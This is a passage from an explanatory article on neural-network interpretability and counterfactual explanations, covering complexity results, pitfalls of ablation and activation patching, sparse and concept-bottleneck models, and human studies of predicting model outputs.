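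The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network that outputs 0 for inputs that solve the puzzle and at least M for all others. The target output is 0, and the total to minimize is the squared error plus a penalty for changing the input. Suppose the penalty is never more than 10, and a method is guaranteed to return a total at most 1,000 times the best one. We set M to 101. If the puzzle has a solution, the best total is at most 10, so the method must return a total of at most 10,000. Any input that fails the puzzle has a squared error of at least 101², which is 10,201, so the method must return a solution. Looser guarantees require a larger M, but even for an exponential factor, M is short enough to write down.

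As with tree ensembles, the proof uses cases where it is hard to find any input that reaches the target, so the theorem does not cover a lender that already knows many approved inputs. Artelt and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues about the size of the change itself. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a total change within about ln n times the smallest possible on every ReLU network with n units. For 1,000 units, this factor is about 7.

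### Monotonic models and nearest neighbours

Artelt and colleagues also survey earlier results and list counterfactuals as fast to compute for monotonic models, in which moving a feature in its favourable direction never turns a yes into a no. This cannot mean that the smallest change is fast to find in every such model. The camera network is monotonic, because adding a camera never uncovers a street, yet its smallest change is hard to find.

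We can, however, quickly find a change with no unnecessary parts. We start with every feature at its most favourable value, then restore the original values one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the answer is still yes. On the map with six streets, we would start with cameras everywhere. Removing the three between the centre and the dead ends first would leave one camera in the centre and three at the dead ends. We couldn't remove any of these four, although three cameras in the right places would have been enough.

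Nearest-neighbour models give a new input the majority label of the k closest training examples. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, show that the difficulty of finding the smallest change depends on how we measure distance. Suppose k is 1 and we use straight-line distance. An input x is at least as close to an approved example a as to a refused example b if

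|x − a|² ≤ |x − b|²

The |x|² terms cancel, leaving a linear inequality:

2(b − a)·x ≤ |b|² − |a|²

The inputs closest to a therefore form a region with flat sides, like a leaf of an oblique tree. We solve one quadratic program for each approved example to find the nearest point in its region, then keep the nearest of these points. With k = 3, an input is approved if two approved examples are at least as close to it as every refused example except possibly one. Each choice of two approved examples and one refused example to leave out gives a region, so 500 approved and 500 refused examples give about 62 million regions. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed k, but the work grows very quickly with k, and Barceló and colleagues give evidence that this growth is unavoidable.

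If we instead add up the absolute changes, the terms don't cancel and the problem is NP-complete. It is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features. Even so, with k = 1, standard solvers took less than two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. For one black-and-white image of a handwritten 4, the smallest change that made the model output 9 altered 13 of the 784 pixels.

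### Adding a second model

Lenders may want the changed input to look realistic, and may train a second model to check this. *Hard to Explain* proves that if this second model is a ReLU network, the minimum-change problem becomes NP-complete even for decision diagrams and perceptrons.

All the difficulty can come from the judge, even when the tree is trivial. Suppose a tree rejects only one combination of features. An applicant with that combination would be approved after any change. But if the judge is a camera network and her features are all 0, her smallest realistic change is the smallest set of cameras that covers the map.

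Adding a second linear model can make what-if questions about a linear model computationally hard, because two thresholds can fix a total exactly. If the lender's model requires changes that gain at least 100 points, and the judge uses the same weights but accepts only changes that gain at most 100, the applicant has to find changes that gain exactly 100. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

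What-if questions about a decision tree stay easy to answer when its judge is another tree. We attach a copy of the judge to every approving leaf and search the combined tree, which has at most 1,024 leaves if each tree has 32. The first table does not show this advantage of trees over linear models.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* finds a similar difference in ensembles. Explanations are fast to compute for ensembles of a few trees, but remain intractable for ensembles of linear models, even when the number of models is fixed. With three trees of 32 leaves each, there are at most 32,768 combinations of leaves to check. With many trees, the problem is hard even if every tree is tiny.

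### The kind of counterfactual also matters

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual and study how hard each is to find when the model is a logical formula with yes-or-no features. One type, which only has to hold while the other features stay the same, is NP-hard to find. A stronger type, which has to hold whatever values the other features take, can be found with a single run of the model.

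This is possible because we only need to check the output after changing every feature. If a set of changes works whatever the other features are, it must also work when all the others change. So if changing every feature leaves the output the same, no counterfactual of the stronger type exists. If the output changes, the full set of changes is a valid answer, since no other features remain. For our applicant with three noes, the answer would be to change all three, which is correct but not very useful, because changing any two would be enough. When features have three or more possible values, there are many ways to change all of them, and the problem is NP-hard again.

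Checking an answer can also be harder than finding one. One run shows whether a proposed change works, but confirming that no smaller change works is coNP-complete, or as hard as confirming that a logic puzzle has no solution. Checking whether a proposed answer is of the stronger type is also coNP-complete, although finding some answer of that type takes one run.

### What a worst-case ranking leaves open

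These theorems compare whole classes of models, and a class counts as hard if some of its members are. The lender's network with two hidden units belongs to the hard class, but we could answer the reverse question by checking four activation patterns. Networks could not have ranked as easier than linear models, because a perceptron is a linear model and also a network with no hidden layers.

The ranking also measures work relative to the size of the model, and different types of model can need very different sizes to represent the same function. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions. A linear model can represent this rule with 21 equal weights. A decision tree must test at least 11 conditions on every path before it can decide, so it needs at least 2,048 leaves. Searching that tree is fast for its size, but searching the linear model takes much less work.

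Most of the results are for yes-or-no features. Artelt and colleagues describe numerical features as largely unexplored, and they found no complexity results for counterfactuals that account for cause and effect. Numerical features can make the problem easier if there are few of them, because a network with one hidden layer then has relatively few activation patterns to check, whatever its weights are.

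A proof of NP-completeness does not establish how often hard cases occur in trained models. The best exact solvers worked well on small trained networks, but often not on deeper ones. Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases and suggest that a reasonable counterfactual may often be good enough even if it is not the smallest.

The theorems also don't show what people can understand. They put a linear model with tens of thousands of weights in the same class as one with three, and a tree with thousands of leaves in the same class as one with four. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* acknowledges that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and does not present its own as the right one.

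## Why hidden-unit activity does not foretell the output

The exact methods for networks use the weights. Each hidden unit's activity, the number it outputs for the current input, is quicker to check, but it fails to predict how the network's output will change, even for the lender's two-unit network. The table shows what happens as our applicant's income rises while she still owes 20,000 and has one past default.

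| Income | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | refusal |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | **approval** |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | **approval** |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | refusal |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | −2.5 | refusal |

h₁ rises from each row to the next, while the decision turns to approval and then back to refusal. The second turn comes from h₂, which is 0 in the first three rows. Someone who saw only the activities at her current income would have no reason to think that h₂ mattered.

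If we know the outgoing weights, we can compute a row's score from its hidden-unit activities. At an income of 70,000, the score is 4 − 3·1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But a what-if question is about a different row, so we also have to know how the change in income affects each unit's activity. That depends on the incoming weights, which we can't work out from the activities.

Units that are off are the least informative. The weighted sum in h₂ is −2 at an income of 40,000 and −0.1 at 59,000, but h₂ outputs 0 in both cases. A raise of 10,000 leaves h₂ off in the first case but brings it to 0.9 in the second, which lowers the score by 2.7 points. h₁ adds only 1 point, so the score falls from 1.4 to −0.3 and the approval becomes a refusal.

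### From activity to effect

At an income of 80,000, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 2. Although h₂ is less active, it has the larger effect on the score, because its outgoing weight is −3. It contributes −6, while h₁ contributes 5.

With more layers, even a hidden unit's outgoing weight is not enough to predict how the output will change. Suppose the lender adds a second layer with a unit that outputs max(0, h₁ − 2). If h₁ rises from 1 to 2, the new unit stays at 0 and nothing after it changes, but if h₁ rises from 3 to 4, the new unit rises by 1.

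The size of an activity is also arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and the constant of h₂ by 10, which gives max(0, 10·income − 60). We then divide its outgoing weight by 10, which gives −0.3. Since max(0, 10z) is 10 times max(0, z), every score stays the same. But at an income of 70,000, h₂ is now 10 instead of 1, so it looks more active than h₁, which is still 4. Any positive factor would work, and we could use a different one for each unit. So it makes sense to compare one unit's activity across inputs, but not to compare the activities of different units.

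Two networks can even disagree about which units are on and still give the same outputs. Suppose we replace h₂ by two units, u = max(0, income) and v = max(0, 6 − income), and calculate

score = h₁ − 3·u − 3·v + 16.5

For any income from 0 to 60,000, u and v add up to 6, so the score is h₁ − 1.5, as before. Above 60,000, v is 0 and the score is h₁ − 3·income + 16.5, which also matches the original network. The score begins to fall at 60,000 in both networks, but in the original a unit switches on at that point, while in the new version v switches off. Below 60,000, each rise in u comes with an equal fall in v, so their effects cancel.

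So two lenders' networks could make the same decision about every applicant even though their hidden units behave in opposite ways. No rule based only on hidden-unit activity could correctly predict the decisions of both networks.

### One unit for several features, several units for one

An applicant at (7, 2, 1) and another at (4, 0, 0) both have an h₁ of 4, but the network refuses the first and approves the second, whose score is 2.5. h₁ combines income, debt and defaults into one number, so many different applicants share the same value. If h₁ rises from 1 to 2, the applicant may have earned 10,000 more or paid off 10,000 of debt, but only the extra income brings her closer to the point where h₂ switches on.

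Income affects both hidden units. Above 60,000, each extra 10,000 lowers the output by two points, but someone who traced the raise through h₁ alone would expect the output to rise by one.

Larger networks mix features much more thoroughly. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it is active for seemingly unrelated inputs. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. For example, suppose concept A raises the first of two units by 1, concept B raises the second by 1, and concept C raises both by 1. If both units are at 1, the input may contain C or both A and B. Looking at either unit alone is even less informative, because the first unit, for instance, is at 1 whether the input contains A or C.

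### Changing a unit and watching the output

We can learn more by intervening, which means setting a unit's value ourselves and seeing how the output changes. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which we fix the unit at a constant such as zero. If we ablate h₂ for an applicant at (7, 2, 1), her score rises from −0.5 to 2.5, so she would get the loan if not for h₂. We could not have learned this from the activities without also knowing the weights.

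For our applicant at (4, 2, 1), ablating h₂ changes nothing, because h₂ is already 0. This result is correct for her present income, but it does not mean that h₂ is irrelevant to her.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) examines several ways such experiments mislead. He focuses on activation patching, in which researchers run a network on two inputs, copy one unit's activity from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. We can do this for the applicant by running the network with incomes of 40,000 and 70,000.

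| h₁ taken from | h₂ taken from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| income 4 | income 4 | −0.5 |
| income 7 | income 4 | 2.5 |
| income 4 | income 7 | −3.5 |
| income 7 | income 7 | −0.5 |

The raise adds 3 points through h₁ and takes 3 away through h₂. Someone who compared only the two ordinary runs would see an unchanged score and might conclude that neither unit did anything.

This is also a case of what Mueller calls non-transitivity. Income raises h₁, and h₁ raises the score, but increasing income from 40,000 to 70,000 does not change the score. Mueller's example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life.

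Dependence does carry along a chain if the input affects the output only through the middle step. Debt affects the lender's score only through h₁, so any change in debt that alters h₁ also alters the score. Mueller argues that single units will rarely be such bottlenecks. A network with one hidden layer of ten units has ten routes from an input to the output, and a network with two such layers has a hundred. All the units of a layer together can be a bottleneck, but then we again have to track all of them at once.

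Researchers therefore have to decide which parts of a network to keep in an explanation. If they keep only the parts that change the output by themselves, they can lose the steps that connect those parts to the input. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had mapped how the model continues a numbered list, writing "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their map is made of features, which are learned combinations of units that are easier to describe than single units. One feature promoted the next item in a sequence, but the map showed nothing leading into that feature. Mueller found the missing steps when he searched for what affected the feature instead of what affected the final output. Some early features were active for particular numbers, later ones for any run of numbers, and still later ones for increasing runs.

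The wider search also found features of doubtful value, such as one for numbers inside a certain citation format. But an explanation without the missing steps would be of little use for what-if questions, because it would not cover how a change to the text affects the feature.

### Redundant units and backups

Ablation can also miss a unit that is working, if another unit does the same job. Suppose a network calculates

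score = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

and the units a and b are both at 1. The score is 1. If we ablate a, the score is still 1, and if we ablate b instead, it is still 1. Only when we ablate both does it fall to 0. Testing one unit at a time, we would conclude that neither has any effect. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the bottle would have broken without the first rock and also without the second.

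Sometimes the second unit becomes active only when the first one fails. Suppose b = max(0, 0.8 − a) and the score is a + b. When a is 1, b is 0 and the score is 1. If we ablate a, b rises to 0.8, so the score falls by only 0.2, even though a had supplied the whole score. Ablating b alone changes nothing. Mueller notes that other researchers have found such backups in language models, and that we can find them by ablating the main part first and then looking for what has taken over.

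Units that act at the same time are harder to find, since nobody knows in advance which ones to ablate together. A layer of 50 units has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Mueller recommends switching units on as well as off. In the first example, if both units start at 0, setting either one to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, an effect that ablation missed. In the lender's network, setting h₂ to 1 at our applicant's present income lowers her score by 3 points, although removing h₂ did not change it.

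It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet shown simultaneous redundancy of this strict kind in large language models. Units with similar effects usually add to each other, so each makes a measurable difference. But researchers can often remove large parts of a trained network with little loss of performance, so some redundancy must be common.

### Do the most recognisable units matter most?

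When people look through a network's hidden units, they naturally notice the ones that are active for only one kind of input, such as pictures of cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these units matter more than others. For each unit, they found the class of images with the highest average activity and calculated

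selectivity = (average for that class − average for the rest) / (average for that class + average for the rest)

A unit that averages 9 for images of the digit four and 1 for all other digits has a selectivity of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class.

They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew. They did this with a network with two hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the two photograph networks, they set whole feature maps to zero, which are groups of units that apply the same weights to different places in the image.

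In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In the 11-layer network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity didn't predict importance in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with a second measure, on which units can also score well by carrying information about several classes.

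A unit's importance may still be predictable. Earlier work on shrinking networks had found that the total size of a feature map's weights predicts how much removing the map hurts performance. Morcos and colleagues compared this total with selectivity and found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the 11-layer network. This fits the lender's example, where we needed the weights to get from activity to effect.

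They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. If this holds generally, the networks people most want to use are the ones whose output is hardest to predict from any single unit.

These results have limits. The study measured selectivity for whole classes, and units selective for something finer, such as a texture, might behave differently. The comparison removed units one at a time, so it could have missed important units that had backups. The replacement value also matters, since fixing feature maps at their average activity did more damage in the 11-layer network than fixing them at zero. The increase in error is an average over many images, so even a unit that scores low on this measure could determine the output for a few of them.

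### One network, thousands of explanations

Interventions might still lead to a full account of what each unit does that would let us answer any what-if question. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is only one such account, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same answers for all four combinations of inputs, but their intermediate steps are different.

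One strategy starts from the network. Méloux and colleagues tested each part that connects the inputs to the output, with everything else removed, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to match each unit in a circuit to a logical step, such as AND or OR, whose value fits the unit's activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

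The other strategy starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for units that behave like its steps under intervention. If replacing a step's value changes the algorithm's answer, replacing the matching units' activity must change the network's output in the same way. This test is demanding, but when only two algorithms were proposed, both passed perfectly, and 159 ways of matching steps to units remained.

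Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match under the second strategy, and none had exactly one reading under the first. The true numbers are higher, because the search skipped the larger circuits. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

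Part of the problem also appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of 3 units. The three small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues consider the objection that none of this matters as long as an explanation makes correct predictions. This is a good objection for what-if questions. A lender with an accurate formula for the network's decisions doesn't need to know which of two equivalent calculations the network performs. The network with h₂ and the network with u and v have different units but approve the same applicants.

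Researchers can check an explanation only on the inputs they have, and explanations that agree on all of those inputs can disagree about the changes someone wants to ask about. Suppose nobody in the lender's records earns more than 60,000. The explanation "the score is h₁ − 1.5, and h₂ does nothing" then fits every record and passes every ablation on those records, but it gives the wrong decision for our applicant at 70,000.

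### Descriptions that predict a unit's activity

A convincing description is weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, the paper reports that several popular methods for explaining neural networks, including some that use interventions, have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. It recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives.

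One such test is to predict a unit's activity from its description. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reports a large-scale test of this kind on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on individual units and wrote a short description of each. Another model then used the description to judge whether the unit would be strongly active somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

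A harder test used the descriptions to estimate a unit's activity word by word. Removing the unit makes the language model's predictions worse, and substituting the estimated activity repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. This result covered only the unit's strong activity. The agents could also write passages that made units more active than any text in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

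Tigges and colleagues found that most units have one main role, and that their strongest activity matters most. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activities in each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. So in this model, activity is on average a better guide to effect than the lender's example might suggest.

However, an average over many passages doesn't determine any single decision. For an applicant at (6.1, 3.5, 1), h₁ is 1.6 and h₂ is only 0.1, but her score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.2. If h₂ had been 0, the network would have approved her.

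The tests also show only that people or models can often predict when a unit will be active. This is an improvement on descriptions that merely sound right, but answering a what-if question also requires predicting how all the affected units change together and how those changes affect the output.

### Sparse final layers

Researchers can make the output easier to predict from hidden units by changing the network. In most networks that classify images or text, the last step is a linear model whose features are the last layer of hidden units. It usually has too many weights for anyone to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the trained hidden layers unchanged and replaced the last step with a sparse linear model. On ImageNet, using 20 to 30 units per class instead of 2,048 lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

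The largest weights in an ordinary final layer can be misleading. Wong and colleagues tested a network that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. When they kept only the five units with the largest weights, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, barely better than guessing. With the sparse final layer, the top five units reached 90.4%, the same as the full sparse model.

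They then used the units to construct counterfactuals. In a sentence that the model judged positive, they found a word that activated a unit with a positive contribution, and replaced that word with one that pushed the same unit the other way. For example, changing "likable" to "irritating" in "something likable about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34 (below 0.5 is negative). Such replacements changed the decision 73.1% of the time with the sparse final layer and 52.2% with the ordinary one.

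The sparse layer also exposed a fault in a model that detects toxic comments. Other researchers had trained it to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues looked at its hidden units and found that it now treated these words as strong evidence against toxicity. This led them to correctly predict that adding the single word "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment could change the output to non-toxic. It did so 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time with the model's ordinary final layer.

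But more than a quarter of the word replacements failed, even though the final layer was simple. If Δh lists the changes in the hidden units, the score changes by w·Δh, as in any linear model. Sparsity makes w easy to read, but Δh still depends on all the earlier layers. A new word can change several units, and its effect on each can depend on the rest of the sentence. Likewise, the final layer of the lender's network has only two weights, 1 and −3, but someone who knows both can't work out what a raise would do without knowing when h₂ switches on.

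### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck fixes the meaning of its units in advance. The designer chooses some concepts, labels the training examples with them, and trains one unit to predict each concept. The output depends on the input only through these units.

Suppose the lender trains one unit to score whether an applicant can afford the repayments and another to score whether she pays on time, each from 0 to 1. It approves her if the two scores add up to at least 1.2. Our applicant has 0.5 for affordability and 0.6 for punctuality. We can see at once that raising affordability to 0.6 would be enough if punctuality stayed the same. A loan officer who thinks her affordability score is wrong can also correct it and get a new decision.

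However, she cannot change her affordability score directly. She can earn more or owe less, but the bottleneck doesn't show how much of either change would raise the score by 0.1. If an ordinary network calculates the concepts, predicting how her income or debt affects the score is the original problem with a different output. Earning more might also lower her punctuality score, if the network learned some odd connection between income and punctuality, and then she would still be refused.

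### Weight-sparse networks

To make the earlier layers readable as well, one can force most of the weights throughout the network to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers, the type of network used for language models. They trained the transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a change can spread along only a few routes.

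For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

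One task was to close a list with the right number of brackets, one for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the text so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and each list has eight symbols so far. A nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.25 and a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.125, so the model gets both right.

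We can use this account to predict the model's mistakes. If the nested list grows to 16 symbols with no further opening brackets, the average falls to 0.125 and the model should close the list with only one bracket. If an unmatched opening bracket appears in a comment before a simple list, the average rises and the model should close the list with two. Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of change, and the model made the predicted mistakes. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

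This is the best example so far of people using an account of a transformer's hidden units to answer forward questions about it. It worked because the account covered every step from the symbols in the text, through the units, to the output. The averaging unit's activity alone would not have been enough.

The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units, though less than in ordinary models. Some units also carried information in how active they were, so knowing whether they were on or off was not enough.

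More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They have started to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary model's activity. In one test, they used text with a double quotation mark and altered the sparse unit that records the type of mark. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. The test shows the effect of changing the unit, but not which changes to the text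 would have changed the unit's activity.

For the largest models, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks through their components and towards research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

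## Whether people can foresee the answer

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested the common view that people can tell what a small tree or linear model will do after a change but will struggle with a network. Each of the 1,000 participants worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network, in random order.

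The models were trained on four made-up datasets with two, three or five features. The features had names like a, b and c, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. All the models classified their test data perfectly.

Participants first ran each model by hand. The tree was a diagram that they followed from the top. The logistic regression was a worksheet with blanks for each product, the total and the final probability. For the network, they filled in the same worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. They then answered a what-if question by saying whether the output would be yes or no if one feature had a slightly different value. They could see their completed worksheet, but it had no blanks for a second calculation.

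For each model, Slack and colleagues chose eight pairs of original and changed inputs. The output was yes for half of the original inputs and half of the changed ones, and the two outputs differed in half of the pairs, so someone who guessed or always repeated the first answer would be right half the time. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried.

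| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| What-if question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (**54%**) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better on the decision tree than on the logistic regression or the neural network. They also did better on the logistic regression than on the network when they answered the what-if question, but not clearly better when they ran the model.

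People's 54% accuracy on the neural network is not distinguishable from guessing once we correct for the 28 statistical tests that Slack and colleagues considered. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.03, which is weak evidence that people did slightly better than chance.

Participants did this badly even though they could see all the hidden-unit values and weights. In one example, a falls from −85 to −89 while b stays at −17. Before the change, the units in the first hidden layer have values of 206.54, 16.42 and 0, and all three units in the next layer are at 0. The change raises the two active units, but neither has a positive weight into the next layer, so that layer stays at 0 and the output cannot change. To work this out from the worksheet, participants had to trace the change through two layers.

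Arithmetic mistakes explain part of the poor result. Of the 556 people who had run the network correctly, 337 (61%) also got the what-if question right, compared with 162 of the other 374 (43%). Someone who starts from the wrong output and correctly judges that the change makes no difference will still give the wrong answer. Among people who had run the model correctly, 83% got the what-if question right for the tree and 72% for the logistic regression, so the ranking of the three models stays the same.

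The logistic regression's score is also surprisingly low. More than a third of participants got the what-if question wrong, although answering it requires only one multiplication and one addition.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict how hard any model is to follow. They counted the operations that a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In a tree, each test on the path takes three operations, which are fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and making the comparison. The leaf takes two more. A path with d tests therefore takes

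3d + 2

operations, which is 17 for five tests and 32 for ten.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour to run a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number rose. A logistic regression or a network takes the same number of operations for every input, so the study had only a narrow range of counts for each, and the two ranges did not overlap.

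People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the study had no tree or logistic regression of that size. This makes the main result harder to interpret, since people may have failed because the model was a network or simply because it took so many operations.

### Other differences between the models

The layout also differed, and with a tree, participants could answer the what-if question by following the diagram again, which amounts to rerunning the model. This would explain why their scores on the two tasks were almost identical. Slack and colleagues note that people spent much less time on the what-if questions, which suggests that they were not starting again. The time difference is less convincing evidence for trees, because following a second path takes little time once the diagram is familiar.

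A different layout might have changed the ranking. Two inequalities are enough to describe when the lender's network approves an application, and someone who had them could answer a what-if question without a worksheet.

The size of the networks is also unclear. The text describes one hidden layer of three units, as does a shorter workshop version by Slack and colleagues, but the worksheet in the figure has two such layers. With two features, a network with one hidden layer requires 9 multiplications and a network with two requires 18, while the logistic regression requires 2. A fault in the survey also removed two of the eight tree questions for one dataset, so the questions may not have been perfectly balanced.

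People could not guess the answers from experience because the data was made up. Loan officers, however, know that debt usually counts against an applicant. That knowledge would help them with the lender's linear model but could mislead them about the network, which refuses some people because their income is too high.

### Longer rules and more weights

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of one kind of model, the decision set, which is a list of if-then rules. They wrote the decision sets by hand to resemble trained ones. The rules described which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien in various circumstances. The researchers ran six experiments with 150 people each, and their analysis covers the 367 people who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question.

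In the simulation task, people used the rules to choose a recommendation. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one circumstance would alter the alien's satisfaction with a given recommendation. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were 31% to 82% lower. These differences were clear in five of the six experiments.

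The what-if question was no harder than simulation for the trees that Slack and colleagues used, probably because people only had to give the new output. Here people had to work out the outcomes before and after the change and compare them.

Longer rule sets slowed people by around 10 seconds, and newly defined concepts slowed them by around 20. Repeating a condition in several rules made little difference. None of this clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy first. People were also faster when a recurring condition was written into each rule than when it was named and defined separately, so naming intermediate concepts does not necessarily make a model easier to use.

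*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied how much of a linear model people could see. In the first of four experiments, about 1,000 people guessed the prices a model would predict for New York apartments. One model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The other used the same weights and six more features. Some people saw the weights and others saw only example predictions. For the ten ordinary apartments in the test, both models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in people's guesses came from the presentation.

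People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. People apparently did better by learning from examples than by trying to use eight weights, even though eight features are few for machine learning.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing mistakes. The models priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms very high, at about $1.5 million, and people who saw the weights corrected this less than people who didn't. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

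This study measured only how well people predict outputs for new inputs. Participants did not have to say how a change to an apartment would affect its predicted price.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation might help people who cannot predict a network's answers from its calculations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, some of whom took part twice. One set of networks classified film reviews, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

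In the what-if test, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered input, and predicted the new output. They then answered the same questions with an explanation of the original output. The output changed in half of the pairs. Without explanations, students were right 63.1% of the time.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weights of a simple linear model fitted near the input (LIME) | +5.3 |
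| A rule under which the output rarely changes (Anchor) | +5.7 |
| The most similar learned example (Prototype) | **+9.5** |
| A series of edits that ends in a different output (Decision Boundary) | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +7.4 |

The margins of error were about 8 to 12 points, and only the result for learned examples was statistically significant. With five explanations and two kinds of test, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The series of edits, which is the closest of the five to a counterfactual explanation, had the smallest estimated benefit.

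An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output, as one film review shows. The network judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and the rule-based explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made this output very likely. The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't indicate what the new output would be, which was negative. After people had seen the various explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions for the altered review were right.

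Students also rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. Asking people whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can foresee the answer.

### Learning from counterfactuals

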